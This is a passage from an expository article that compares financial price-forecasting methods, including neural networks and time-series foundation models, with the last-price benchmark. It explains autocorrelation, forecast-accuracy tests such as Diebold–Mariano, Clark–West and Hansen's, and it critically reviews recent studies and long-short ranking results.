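Before that date, the daily autocorrelation was positive for all 20 indexes and averaged 0.094. Afterwards it was negative for 16 of them and averaged −0.026. The S&P 500's autocorrelation fell from 0.103 to −0.076. When Baltussen and colleagues left a gap of one day between the two returns being compared, the average for the earlier period dropped from 0.094 to −0.009. Stale prices and slow reactions to news would produce that result if the delays rarely lasted more than a day.

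Faster trading could explain a fall in the autocorrelation to zero, but not a negative value. Baltussen and colleagues link the change to products that let investors trade a whole index at once, such as index futures and exchange-traded funds (ETFs). When investors buy many futures, the futures price rises above the value of the underlying shares. Other traders profit from the gap by selling the futures and buying the shares, which pushes up the whole index. If no news justified the purchases, the index later falls back.

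Index products became more popular over the same period that daily index returns became more likely to reverse, but two trends rising together are weak evidence that one caused the other. The dates when index futures were introduced are more informative because they range from 1982 to 2000. An index's behaviour usually changed within a few years of its first futures contract, and the change tended to come later in countries where futures were introduced later.

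A comparison within Japan makes a coincidence even less likely. The Nikkei 225 weights companies by share price, so some small companies have a much larger weight in it than their market value would justify. After Nikkei futures began trading, autocorrelation fell more for these companies than for those with unusually low weights. A change affecting the whole Japanese market would not easily explain this difference.

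Baltussen and colleagues also tested a strategy for profiting from the reversals. It bet against the last four days' returns with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which are proportional to the weights on the autocorrelations in VR(5). After March 1999, its yearly Sharpe ratio was 0.63 across all the indexes and 0.67 for the S&P 500, compared with an average of 0.36 for holding the indexes. These figures are before costs. The strategy requires frequent trading, and Baltussen and colleagues warn that costs might make it unprofitable for many investors.

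Market-wide reversals also affect single stocks, but Lewellen's comparisons between stocks leave them out. If the market accounts for 30% of the variance in a large company's returns and has an autocorrelation of −0.075, and the remaining 70% has an autocorrelation of −0.004, the stock's own autocorrelation is about −0.025, for an R² of 0.06%. That is about 40 times the one in the table for large companies, but it lowers the RMSE by only about 0.05 cents on a $100 stock with a daily standard deviation of 1.5%.

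### Evidence that includes years after 2019

Portnaya reports a daily autocorrelation of −0.081 and a two-day variance ratio, VR(2), of 0.919 from 1993 to 2026 for SPY, the largest S&P 500 ETF in her sample. The previous day's return explains about 0.66% of the variance in daily returns (R²). These estimates cover the whole period, so they do not show how strong the reversals have been since 2019.

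Bid-ask bounce cannot be the main cause of the negative autocorrelation in SPY's daily returns. By Roll's formula, the gap between SPY's midpoint and its bid or ask would have to be about 0.28% of the price to explain it, but Portnaya puts the actual gap at 0.01–0.03%. Portnaya attributes most of the remainder to stale prices of the underlying stocks. That is doubtful, because stale prices make an index's autocorrelation positive in Lo and MacKinlay's model.

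Portnaya also tested whether the direction of one day's return helps predict the direction of the next, and found no significant effect (p = 0.11). She concludes that yesterday's return predicts only the size of today's move. However, predictable size alone would not explain a nonzero autocorrelation, because the size of a martingale's moves can be predictable even though its autocorrelation is zero. A more plausible explanation is that reversals are strongest after very large moves. A 9% fall followed by a 9% rise greatly affects the autocorrelation but counts as only one reversal in a test of direction.

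*Mean-Reversion Is Waning* (2021), a post on the trading blog Price Action Lab, reports that the autocorrelation of the S&P 500's daily returns over the latest 252 trading days fell just below −0.40 after the crash of March 2020 and stayed below −0.35 for about a year. A few violent days could have kept it that low long after trading had calmed, because each return stays in the 252-day window for a year. An autocorrelation of −0.40 would imply an R² of 16%, but a forecast made on an ordinary day is unlikely to do that well.

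*A Century of Market Reversals* (Bogousslavsky, LeBaron and Pontiff, 2023) studies the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies from 1933 to 2022. Stale prices are a minor problem in this index because its stocks trade constantly. The correlation between one day's return and the next was −0.046 when the first day's return was negative and 0.011 otherwise. Reversals were also stronger when predicted volatility was high. Both results fit the liquidity explanation, since losses leave market makers with less capital and volatility makes shares riskier for them to hold.

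### What a forecaster could have known at the time

A researcher who calculates an autocorrelation from 20 years of data uses returns that a forecaster working at the time did not yet have. If the forecaster uses a slope of b from earlier data and the true autocorrelation in the next period is ρ, the out-of-sample R² against the last price, ignoring the small average return, is

R² = 2bρ − b².

This is positive only if ρ has the same sign as b and is more than half as large in absolute value. So the forecaster can do worse than the last price even when the old pattern persists but is weaker.

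Lewellen's estimates for the S&P 500 show how poorly one period's autocorrelation could have forecast returns in the next. The first-order autocorrelation was 0.222 in 1960–1979, 0.048 in 1980–1999 and −0.075 in 2000–2019. Using the first period's value to forecast the second would have given an R² of about −2.8%, and using the second period's value in the third would have given about −0.9%. Each period's own autocorrelation, squared, suggests a positive R² of 4.9%, 0.2% and 0.6%, respectively.

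The Sharpe ratios that Baltussen and colleagues report have the same weakness. Betting against recent returns after 1999 looks sensible now that we know the sign of the serial correlation changed, but in March 1999, decades of data favoured the opposite bet.

Updating the estimate more often would have helped, but the updated estimates would have been noisy. An autocorrelation estimated from the latest 1,000 days has a standard error of at least 0.03, which is large compared with a true value of −0.075. A shorter window would follow changes faster but give even noisier estimates.

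Averages over long periods can also hide patterns that lasted for only part of the period. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (2025) averages autocorrelations across many assets and finds that, outside cryptocurrencies, they quickly become indistinguishable from zero as the gap between returns grows. Lewellen estimates the S&P 500's autocorrelation at 0.023 over all 60 years, with a t-statistic of 1.75, although it was clearly positive in the first 20 years and clearly negative in the last 20.

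Daily returns may be autocorrelated even if past returns have no effect on later ones. Pukthuanthong, Roll and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *Changing Expected Returns Can Induce Spurious Serial Correlation*, point out that occasional shifts in the average return usually create positive autocorrelation. The effect should be small in daily data. If the average return is 0.1% a day in half the sample and zero in the other half, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, the shift creates an autocorrelation of only about 0.0025.

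Both tests can miss nonlinear patterns. Suppose a stock tended to rise after any large move, whether up or down. If its gains and losses were otherwise symmetrical, the first-order autocorrelation would be zero and VR(2) would be 1, but a forecaster who looked at the size of yesterday's move could still beat the last price.

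## Forecast errors compared with the last-price forecast

Comparing forecast errors tests a method directly, even if it uses patterns that an autocorrelation cannot detect. A researcher sets aside a test period, records the method's forecast and the last price for each day in it, and checks which came closer to the actual prices. The differences are usually so small that details of the comparison can determine which forecast appears more accurate.

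### Same days, earlier data only

A model's forecasts and the last-price forecasts must cover the same prices on the same dates. *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares neural networks with the last price for bonds that holders can exchange for the issuer's shares. On 29,514 next-day forecasts, the last price has an RMSE of 2.3577 yuan. Adding 289 forecasts that the researchers had left out because some variables were missing raises it to 2.4019 yuan. This 1.9% increase is about ten times the gap between the last price and their main neural network. A model that skipped those 289 forecasts would look better than a last-price forecast scored on the full set.

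The method must also learn only from data from before the test period. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on 2022 and 2023, chose the settings using the first half of 2024, and tested the networks from July 2024 to December 2025. They dropped every observation whose forecast date and target date fell in different periods. They also scaled each variable using only the training data, because an average over the whole sample would contain information about later prices.

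When the market falls 5% in a day, almost every forecast has a large error. Subtracting one forecast's squared error from another's on the same day removes most of the error they share, so tests of equal accuracy use these daily differences.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. For each day, the researcher calculates

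d = (last-price error)² − (model error)²,

which is positive when the model came closer. The test divides the average of d by its standard error. Forecasts made on consecutive days for h days ahead cover overlapping periods, so their errors are correlated, and the standard error has to allow for this:

DM = average of d ÷ √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) ÷ n].

Here n is the number of forecasts, γ₀ is the variance of d, and γₖ is the covariance between values of d k days apart. For one-day forecasts, only the γ₀ term remains. If the two forecasts are equally accurate and n is large, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin apply the test to absolute errors and add a common correction for small samples. They multiply DM by √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) ÷ n] and compare the result with a t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

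The first section's rule, which adds 50 cents to the last price every day, had an out-of-sample R² of 33% over three days. Its daily differences are 0.75, −0.75 and 1.75. Their average is 0.58 and their variance is 1.06, so DM is 0.98, which the correction lowers to 0.80. With only three days, a rule no better than the last price would do at least this well about a quarter of the time.

The test needs a lot of data to confirm a small gain. Suppose the return is x + e, where x is the best possible forecast and e is an unpredictable shock. The daily difference is then

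d = (x + e)² − e² = x² + 2xe.

If returns have a variance of 1, d has a mean of R² and a standard deviation of about 2√R². The expected test statistic over n days is therefore √(nR²)/2, half the value for a test of the correlation between forecast and return. It reaches 2 after 16/R² days. For a daily R² of 0.4%, that is 4,000 trading days, or about sixteen years, compared with 1,000 days for the correlation test.

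Forecasts for many securities provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts, because securities move together. Zhong and colleagues average the differences across all bonds for each date before testing, so their test uses 367 dates rather than treating 29,514 observations as independent.

### The Clark–West correction

Many models include the last-price forecast as a special case. For example, a regression that forecasts returns from five variables becomes the last-price forecast if all its coefficients are zero. When returns are unpredictable, noise in the estimated coefficients makes the regression's errors larger on average than those of the last-price forecast, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is likely to be negative.

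Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007 that adds this noise back. If the model forecasts a change of f and the actual change is r, the ordinary difference is

d = r² − (r − f)² = 2rf − f².

The correction adds f², which leaves 2rf. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the profit from holding a position proportional to the forecast. The corrected test therefore checks whether the forecasts tend to get the direction right, with more weight on forecasts of larger moves. Its expected statistic is √(nR²), which is twice that of the ordinary test when the forecast is the best possible one.

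A forecast can pass the corrected test without beating the last price. In the earlier example of five coefficients estimated from 1,000 days, a true R² of 0.5% only offset the estimation error, so the regression's forecasts would be no more accurate than the last price. The expected Clark–West statistic still reaches 2 after about 1,600 test days, because returns are predictable. Researchers often refer to the correction when they report an out-of-sample R², as *Forecasting realized volatility in the stock market* (2025) does for volatility, but the R² can be negative even when the corrected statistic is positive and significant.

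### Hansen's test for many models

If a researcher tests 60 worthless models separately at the 5% level, about three will appear to work by luck. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability accounts for this by comparing the best result with what luck alone would produce.

The researcher divides each model's average advantage over the last price by its standard error and keeps the largest value, or zero if no model has an advantage. The researcher then builds many artificial test periods by drawing days at random from the real one, keeping all the models' errors for a given day together because models often fail on the same days. Each model's average advantage is subtracted so that no model is truly better than the last price in the artificial data. The exceptions are very poor models, which keep their poor averages because adding such models would otherwise make a good one harder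 to detect. The p-value is the share of artificial periods in which the best model does at least as well as the best model did in the real one.

Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, applied this test to 60 combinations of model, input and forecast length in each of two markets. No combination had a positive average advantage in either market, so the test statistic was zero and the p-value was 1.

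### Results from 2026

Several of the studies below test time-series foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on large collections of series that can be applied to a new series without refitting. The table also includes *A Search-Then-Forecast Transformer Framework for Mid-Term Stock Price Prediction* (Liu, 2026) and *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026), a summary from the Office of Financial Research, which is part of the US Treasury. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) studies returns across many stocks and uses the zero-return form of the last-price forecast.

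| Study | Target | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin | Daily returns of five US stocks, 1 to 20 days ahead | Zero return | Two of ten reported tests favour the model, both with p = 0.0421 |
| Liu | Daily closes of one Chinese share, 1 to 20 days ahead | Last price | Two of six models have smaller absolute errors in every test, by 2.7% to 5.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Next-day closes of 90 Chinese convertible bonds | Last price | RMSE of 2.3577 yuan for the last price, 2.3619 for a small neural network |
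| Office of Financial Research | 12 sets of asset returns, frequencies not stated in the summary | Historical average | Median R² of −2.5% to −3.8% for three families of methods |
| Upadhyay | US index futures, 5 to 120 minutes ahead | Last price | None of 160 combinations beats the last price |

### Apparent gains on individual shares

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin tested six foundation models and five neural networks trained separately on each stock, over ten 20-day periods between August 2024 and February 2026. Foundation models had the smallest errors of the models tested in eight of ten tasks, but their errors were often larger than those of the zero-return forecast, which predicts the last price. The two significant improvements came from the foundation models Chronos on Amazon, with 8.6% less absolute error, and Moirai on Google, with 22.9% less.

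These gains are too large to accept without further checks. If returns and errors are normally distributed, 22.9% less absolute error corresponds to an R² of about 40%. The two p-values are identical to four decimal places, which would be an odd coincidence for gains of such different sizes. Neither is below 0.005, the threshold after a standard adjustment for ten tests. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin describe the significant cases as exploratory.

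The published errors also suggest that the comparisons do not all cover the same days. For Amazon, Chronos has 8.6% less error than the last-price forecast on ordinary returns but only 0.07% less on log returns, although the two kinds of return are almost equal for daily moves. The published errors and gains imply that the last-price forecast had an average absolute error of about 1.41% in one case and 1.55% in the other, a difference too large to come from the choice of return.

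The Apple results have the same problem. On log returns, TimesFM, another foundation model, has an average error of 1.04% and loses to the zero-return forecast, while Chronos has a larger error of 1.21% and beats it. Averaging the gains period by period could explain a small discrepancy, but it is more likely that the models were tested on different days.

Liu's case study covers Luoyang Molybdenum, a metals company drawn at random from a Shanghai index. The most accurate method was ARMA-GARCH, a classical statistical model that forecasts from recent changes and allows volatility to vary. Its absolute error was 2.7% to 5.6% lower than the last-price forecast's, depending on how many past days it used. A Transformer neural network with over four million parameters also beat the last-price forecast in every test, by 2.7% to 4.7%. The largest network, with 7.5 million parameters, had errors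 14% to 18% higher than the last-price forecast's.

The test set contains only about 88 overlapping 20-day periods, which cover little more time than five separate ones would. The share price rose from 6.09 to 23.99 yuan over the whole sample, but its median close was 6.14, so most of the rise probably came near the end, where the test period lies. Any forecast that sloped upwards would have done well in that period. Liu does not include a random walk with drift, which could have shown how much of the gain in accuracy came from the price rise.

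Another weakness of the Transformer's result is that the network may have learned from price movements that a forecaster could not yet have seen. Liu enlarged the training data with all available periods of four similar stocks, including periods that overlap the test period. Two of the four are copper and gold miners, whose shares are likely to rise and fall with Luoyang Molybdenum's. ARMA-GARCH does not have this problem because Liu fitted it to the target share alone, using only the days before each forecast.

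Liu also shows that a model's apparent accuracy depends heavily on the benchmark. Every model had an R² above 90% when compared with the average price over the preceding months, including those that were less accurate than the last-price forecast.

### Larger samples

Zhong and colleagues have far more data, but theirs covers convertible bonds, not stocks. Convertible bond prices depend partly on the issuer's share price and partly on interest payments and contract terms. The main network, which used nine variables built from past bond prices, had an R² of −0.35% against the last price. The p-value was 0.45, so the data do not show a reliable difference either way. A larger network had an R² of −0.57%, and giving it 39 variables raised this only to −0.42%.

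Two simple methods did significantly worse than the last-price forecast, though by a smaller margin than the networks. Adding each bond's average past return to the last price gave an R² of −0.27%, and a regression on the previous day's change gave −0.23%. These forecasts stay close to the last price, so the daily differences in squared error vary little, and even a small average difference can be significant. The networks' forecasts varied more, which made the differences noisier.

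The results also changed over time. When Zhong and colleagues retrained the networks for each half-year, both networks beat the last price in the second half of 2024, with squared errors 0.45% and 0.48% lower. Both did worse than the last price in each half of 2025, and the larger network's R² fell to −2.4% in the second half. Neither gain in 2024 was significant, but they could have looked promising in a study that ended that December.

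The small network had a lower RMSE than the last price for 50 of the 90 bonds but a higher RMSE overall. Five bonds accounted for 74% of the excess squared error on the bonds where it did worse. These five had one-day price jumps of 25 to 50 yuan, and three of the five bonds rose from below 100 yuan to above 325. Because the errors are in yuan and not percentages, expensive and volatile bonds dominate the total. Absolute error gives jumps less weight, but the last price still had a slightly lower error on that measure, at 1.2129 yuan against 1.2140 for the network.

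*An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* compares 11 methods and a historical average on 25 financial datasets, including stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities, using the same data and cleaning procedures for each method. According to the Office of Financial Research's summary of the paper, deep learning forecast some price gaps between related contracts well, with a median R² of 62%, so the methods can find strong patterns when they exist. For returns, deep learning's median R² was −2.9%. This is only indirect evidence about next-day prices, because the comparison is with a historical average rather than the last price and the summary does not give the frequency of each dataset.

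The Office's summary also reports the mean absolute scaled error, which usually divides a method's error by that of a naive forecast that repeats the latest value. For returns, this means repeating yesterday's return, not yesterday's price. If returns are independent and normal, a forecast of zero has about 71% of the error of this naive forecast. The median scores on returns, 0.746 for the historical average and 0.726 for deep learning, are close to what a forecast with no skill would get.

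Upadhyay tested five foundation models on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 index futures. The models forecast returns over 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes from four versions of the price history, which makes 160 combinations across the two markets. Before scoring the models on data from January 2025 to spring 2026, Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan and required at least 0.5% less absolute error than the last-price forecast. Every combination had at least 0.7% more error than the last-price forecast, and all 160 confidence intervals excluded equal or lower error. On 39 later days in September and October 2026, none of 120 combinations beat the last price.

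A smaller part of the study covered daily forecasts. For the Nasdaq contract, forecasts from Kronos, a foundation model trained on financial data, had a rank correlation of 0.116 with the next session's return over 349 sessions (p = 0.015). Trading on the predicted direction earned $4,682, while holding the contract earned $13,587. Over the next 119 sessions, the correlation was −0.008. For the S&P contract, it was 0.228 in a similar period, but Upadhyay does not claim this as a success because it was one of four results and the main test had already failed.

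Kronos's results also show why rank correlations can be a poor substitute for forecast errors. Within each day, its 30-minute forecasts had an average rank correlation of 0.188 with the actual moves, yet its absolute error was 72% larger than that of the last-price forecast. A crude rule that always predicts a return to the average of the last 400 minutes had a correlation of 0.348. When Upadhyay gave every one-minute return a random sign to make the returns unpredictable, the rule still scored 0.331. This happens because ranking forecasts within a day compares each price with others from the same day, including later ones. A price that is low compared with the rest of the day tends to come before higher prices, even on a random path.

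### Why good forecasts are nearly flat

A price forecast is an average over the paths the price might take, and the average of many jagged paths is smooth. When returns are hard to predict, good forecasts for the next 20 days therefore form an almost straight line from the last price. If a series is close to a random walk, nobody can forecast most of its variation, and a forecast that imitated that variation would have larger errors. *FinTSBridge* (2025), a set of tests for forecasting models, still treats an almost straight forecast as failing to capture the variation in a series, though it notes that such forecasts have small errors on exchange rates.

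The formula R² = 2bρ − b², which the previous section used for an estimated autocorrelation, also shows how forecasting larger moves can increase the error. Here b is the standard deviation of the forecast returns divided by that of the actual returns, and ρ is the correlation between forecast and actual returns. With a correlation of 0.06, the best forecasts vary 6% as much as the actual returns, and forecasts that vary more than 12% as much have a larger mean squared error than the last-price forecast. Forecasts as volatile as the stock would need a correlation above 0.5 to beat the last price.

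Kronos's predicted intraday moves varied about 1.5 times as much as the actual moves. If the two were unrelated, Kronos's typical error would be √(1 + 1.5²), or about 1.8, times that of the last-price forecast. Upadhyay measured 1.72 times, so the size of the predicted moves is enough to explain why Kronos did worse.

The other models' forecasts were smaller but still too large. In a separate check on 2023–2024 data, Upadhyay multiplied each model's forecasts by the factor that fitted best in hindsight. The best error ratios were then between 0.9965 and 1.002, almost a tie with the last-price forecast, and the rescaled forecasts contained hardly any information about direction. The models also predicted moves of about the same size when the real returns had random signs, so a large predicted move was not evidence that a model had detected a pattern.

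Zhong and colleagues give an example of a flatter forecast. One bond closed at 89.67 yuan on 1 July 2024. The network forecast 89.87 for the next day, but the actual close was 92.69. The forecast was closer to the actual close than the last price was, but it missed over 90% of the move.

When networks were trained to forecast the change in price, their forecasts stayed close to the last price. When Zhong and colleagues trained them to forecast the price itself, the R² fell to between −10% and −52%. A network that forecasts the price itself has to learn to reproduce the last price, and small errors in that step can be larger than any gain from finding a pattern.

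### Adjusting the last price by a predicted direction

*Movement Prediction-Adjusted Naive Forecast* (Zhang, 2024) makes the strongest case here that a forecaster can beat the last price. The method starts with the last price and moves it slightly in the direction another model predicts.

Suppose the predicted direction is right with probability p, and that the chance of being right does not depend on the size of the move. Let m be the average absolute change in price. The forecaster moves the last price by a × m in the predicted direction. If the actual change is r, the error has size |r| − am (ignoring its sign) when the direction is right and |r| + am when it is wrong. The average squared error is then

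E[r²] − 2a(2p − 1)m² + a²m².

This is smallest when a = 2p − 1, and the reduction compared with the last price is (2p − 1)²m². For normal returns with an average of zero, m² is 2/π times the variance, so

R² = (2p − 1)² × 2/π.

If price changes are normally distributed, a forecaster who gets 55% of directions right minimizes squared error by shifting the last price a tenth of the average absolute change in the predicted direction. This cuts the squared error by 0.64% and the RMSE by 0.32%. At 52%, the squared error falls by only 0.10%. Large moves are more common in real returns than in a normal distribution, so the square of the average absolute change is a smaller share of the variance. That share averages about 51% in Zhang's eight test series, which makes the cut in squared error at 55% closer to 0.5%.

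Zhang's later *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy* (2026) extends this relationship and concludes that R² can be barely above zero when the hit rate on direction is modest. This assumes that correct calls are no more common on days with large moves. *Introducing the CZAR Loss* (2026) uses a different model, in which forecasts and returns are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The hit rate is then ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so 55% corresponds to an R² of about 2.4%, almost four times as much. In that model, the forecaster knows when the signal is strong and is right more often on large moves. The hit rate alone therefore does not determine R².

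Zhang tested the method on seven American stocks and Brent crude oil from 2014 to 2024, using the second half of the data as the test period. The method's RMSE was lower than the last-price forecast's for all eight series, by 0.32% on average. Zhang predicted each day's direction from the British FTSE index, forecasting a rise in all eight series if the index opened higher than it had the day before.

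Hit rates were lower in the test period than in the earlier data for six of the eight series. Across all eight, test-period hit rates ranged from 51.2% for Google to 56.2% for Goldman Sachs and the oil-services company Halliburton, and averaged 53.9%. With 1,250 days, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The hit rates for Google, Apple and Tesla are therefore indistinguishable from 50%, while the other five are at least three standard errors above it. But these five results are not independent, because they all use the same signal and three of the series depend on oil.

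Zhang chose the eight series because they aligned well with the FTSE, so their hit rates probably overstate what the method would achieve on other stocks. Zhang did not test whether the reductions in error are significant. At a hit rate of 55%, the expected Diebold–Mariano statistic over 1,250 days is only about 1.4.

The timing of the signal is a bigger problem. The FTSE opens about 13 hours before the American close that Zhang forecasts, but about 11 hours after the previous American close, which is the benchmark. The signal includes news that the benchmark price cannot reflect. A forecaster who has seen the FTSE open should compare the method with the latest American price available, for example from futures or overnight trading. Zhang's results suggest that the FTSE helps to update an old price, but they do not show that the method would beat a current one. Any study that forecasts American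 returns from foreign markets, as *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025) also does with daily stock returns, needs a benchmark price as recent as its foreign data.

The gains for Apple, Google and Tesla may also be partly accidental, because Zhang set the size of the adjustment in dollars from the first half of the data, when these shares were much cheaper. For Apple, the adjustment was about 4 cents, while the average daily change in the test period was $1.90. According to Zhang's derivation, the method does worse than the last price if the adjustment is more than twice its ideal size. If Zhang had scaled the adjustment to the later prices, it would have been almost four times the ideal for Apple and Tesla and over four times for Google, so the method would probably have done worse than the last price for all three. For Apple and Google, adding the average past change to the last price gave a slightly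 lower RMSE than Zhang's method.

### What a null result can rule out

What a failure to beat the last price shows depends on how large an effect the test could have detected.

Upadhyay checked this by planting a signal in artificial data. The artificial series kept the sizes of real one-minute moves, but each move repeated the previous move's direction with a chosen probability. The signal counted as detected only if the forecasts had a smaller absolute error than the last price, a significant Diebold–Mariano result on squared error and a significant rank correlation. The models made 2,000 forecasts in each of 11 trials per setting.

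The table shows how often each forecaster passed on the Nasdaq series. The informed forecaster was given the rule that generated the directions. The regression was trained on other series that followed the same rule. TiRex and Chronos-2 are foundation models without that training.

| Chance that a move repeats the last direction | Forecast length | Informed forecaster | Regression | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
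|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 minutes | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| 80% | 5 minutes | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 10 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

If all one-minute moves were the same size, a signal in which each move had an 80% chance of repeating the previous move's direction would give the best five-minute forecast an R² of about 15%, which is very high by market standards. TiRex and Chronos-2 found part of this signal. Their absolute errors were on average 2% to 3% lower than those of the last-price forecast, but this was usually not enough to pass the test on squared error. At 30 minutes, their errors were larger than those of the last-price forecast. Their failure on real data is therefore weak evidence about whether a better method could find a pattern.

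When moves repeated less than about 60% of the time, even the informed forecaster rarely passed. By the same rough calculation, 60% repetition corresponds to an R² of about 0.9% for five-minute forecasts. A smaller real signal could easily have gone unnoticed, though it might still be valuable to a trader with low costs.

Upadhyay also estimated the profit a trader would have made by following every predicted direction. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for that profit exceeded trading costs in 60% of the Nasdaq combinations and 29% of the S&P combinations. The models showed no skill at forecasting the size of returns, but the results do not rule out a profitable signal about their direction.

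The bond study gives a tighter limit. With 95% confidence, the small network's improvement in squared error was at most 0.45%, and the larger one's at most 0.22%. These limits apply only to the networks as trained, not to what another training run or a different method might achieve. A signal within these limits could still be valuable to a trader.

The studies also provide little evidence about forecasts that use more recent or additional data. Zhong and colleagues delayed information about the bond issuers' shares by an extra day to avoid the risk of leakage, so they did not test whether the latest share price helps forecast the bond. The Office of Financial Research gave each method only the past of the series it was forecasting, and Upadhyay had no record of whether a buyer or a seller initiated each trade.

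## Evidence from stock rankings, news and trading results

A model can have larger errors than the last price and still be useful to a trader who only needs to know which stocks will do better. Suppose a model forecasts returns of 4%, 2%, −2% and −4% for four stocks. The market falls, and they return −0.5%, −1.0%, −1.5% and −2.0%. The model's squared errors add up to 33.5, against 7.5 for the last price, so its R² is about −350%. But it put the stocks in the right order. A trader who bought the first two and shorted the last two, in equal amounts, would have gained 1% of the amount placed on each side.

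Doubling every return forecast, or adding the same amount to all of them, changes the squared error but not how the stocks rank. The last-price forecast cannot rank stocks because it gives every stock an expected return of zero.

### Small signals across many stocks

Suppose a model ranks 1,000 stocks every evening, and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.02 with the next day's returns relative to the market, which have a standard deviation of 2% for each stock. For a single stock, the forecasts have an R² of 0.04% and reduce the RMSE on a $100 share by 0.04 cents. The expected t-statistic would take 10,000 trading days, or about 40 years, to reach 2.

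Suppose a trader buys $1 of the top 100 stocks and sells short $1 of the bottom 100. If the forecasts are normally distributed, those in the top tenth lie on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The top group's expected relative return is 0.02 × 1.755 × 2%, or 0.07%, and the bottom group's is −0.07%, so the portfolio should gain 0.14% a day.

Averaging 100 independent returns cuts each group's standard deviation from 2% to 0.2%, so the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of 0.28%. The Sharpe ratio before costs is therefore about 0.5 daily and 7.9 yearly. The expected t-statistic reaches 2 after 16 days.

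If shared moves within industries add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% a day, the yearly Sharpe ratio falls to about 3.9.

### Rankings from past returns

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang tested stock rankings in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (latest version November 2026). Their data cover daily returns in 94 countries and regions from 1990 to 2023, and the main test uses 18 million observations of American stocks from 2001 to 2023. They retrained most models every year on earlier data only, but left the ready-made foundation models unchanged.

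The trading strategy ranked stocks each day by forecast return, bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth, with half the capital on each side. The table shows results for models that used the previous 512 trading days of returns. These results assume equal amounts in each stock and no trading costs. CatBoost, the strongest conventional method on this measure, combines many small decision trees.

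| Model | R² against zero return | Yearly return | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, ready-made | −1.37% | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, ready-made, then adjusted on financial data | −1.89% | −0.9% | −0.32 |
| Chronos, trained from scratch on US returns | −0.59% | 36.8% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, trained from scratch on US returns | −14.75% | 30.1% | 3.61 |
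| TimesFM, trained from scratch on global returns and company data | −1.28% | 50.0% | 7.62 |

None of these models beat the last price on squared error, yet most ranked stocks well. Toto, another ready-made model, is an extreme case, with an R² of −110.78% and a Sharpe ratio of 6.10. Its forecasts were far too large, but their order still contained information. By the formula R² = 2bρ − b², an R² that low means the forecasts varied about as much as the returns themselves.

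Training a model from scratch on financial data worked better than fine-tuning a pre-trained one. More data also helped TimesFM, but the extra data did not have to be financial. When Rahimikia and colleagues replaced the company data with the same amount of artificial series, the Sharpe ratio was still 7.07.

With only five days of past returns as input, off-the-shelf Chronos had a Sharpe ratio of −3.99. The model probably predicted that recent moves would continue, while daily returns tended to reverse. Reversing its ranking would have been profitable before costs, which suggests that the ranking contained information, but a trader would have needed to know in advance to reverse it.

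Most of the profit came from small companies. Among the smallest quarter of stocks, CatBoost's portfolio returned 126% a year, against 1.4% among the largest quarter. CatBoost also beat the last price on squared error for the small stocks, with an R² of 0.59%, but not for the large ones, where R² was −0.28%.

Some of the small-stock result may come from bid-ask bounce, which a model trained on closing prices can learn but a trader cannot exploit.

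### StockGPT

Mai (2024), in *StockGPT*, reports even higher returns from price history alone. StockGPT is designed like a language model, but Mai trained it on daily returns instead of text. He sorted returns into 402 bins, nearly all half a percentage point wide, and treated each bin as a word. The model uses a stock's last 256 returns to give each bin a probability. The forecast is the average of the bins, weighted by these probabilities. Mai trained it once on data up to 2000 and tested it on American stocks from 2001 to 2023.

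A portfolio that bought the top tenth of stocks and sold the bottom tenth earned an average of 119% a year before costs. Mai put a full dollar on each side, while the previous study put half a dollar on each, so the comparable return is about 60%.

StockGPT's forecasts were also too large. A one-point difference in forecast return between two stocks went with only a half-point difference in actual return, so the forecasts varied about twice as much as they should have. Under the same formula for R², forecasts with twice the ideal spread have an R² of zero. StockGPT earned 119% before costs, but by this measure its forecasts of relative returns would be about as accurate as forecasting no difference between stocks.

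Mai reports an R² of 1.2%, but this comes from fitting a new regression to each day's actual returns. Days when the ranking was reversed therefore add to that figure just as days when it was correct do.

The returns depend heavily on which stocks are in the portfolio and when it trades.

| StockGPT portfolio | Yearly return before costs | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts in each stock | 119% | 6.5 |
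| Equal amounts, no shares below $5 | 74% | 4.7 |
| Equal amounts, without the smallest 30% of companies | 50% | 2.9 |
| Weighted by market value | 27% | 1.0 |
| Equal amounts, traded one day later | 26% | 1.7 |
| Weighted by market value, traded one day later | 6% | 0.2 |

The first four portfolios trade at the same closing price that the model uses for its forecast. Bid-ask bounce can therefore appear as profit in the test, as if a trader could buy at the bid. Waiting a day to trade removes most of this effect, along with any real reversal that ends within a day. The remaining profit for the portfolio weighted by market value is statistically indistinguishable from zero (t = 1.2).

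### Headlines read by a language model

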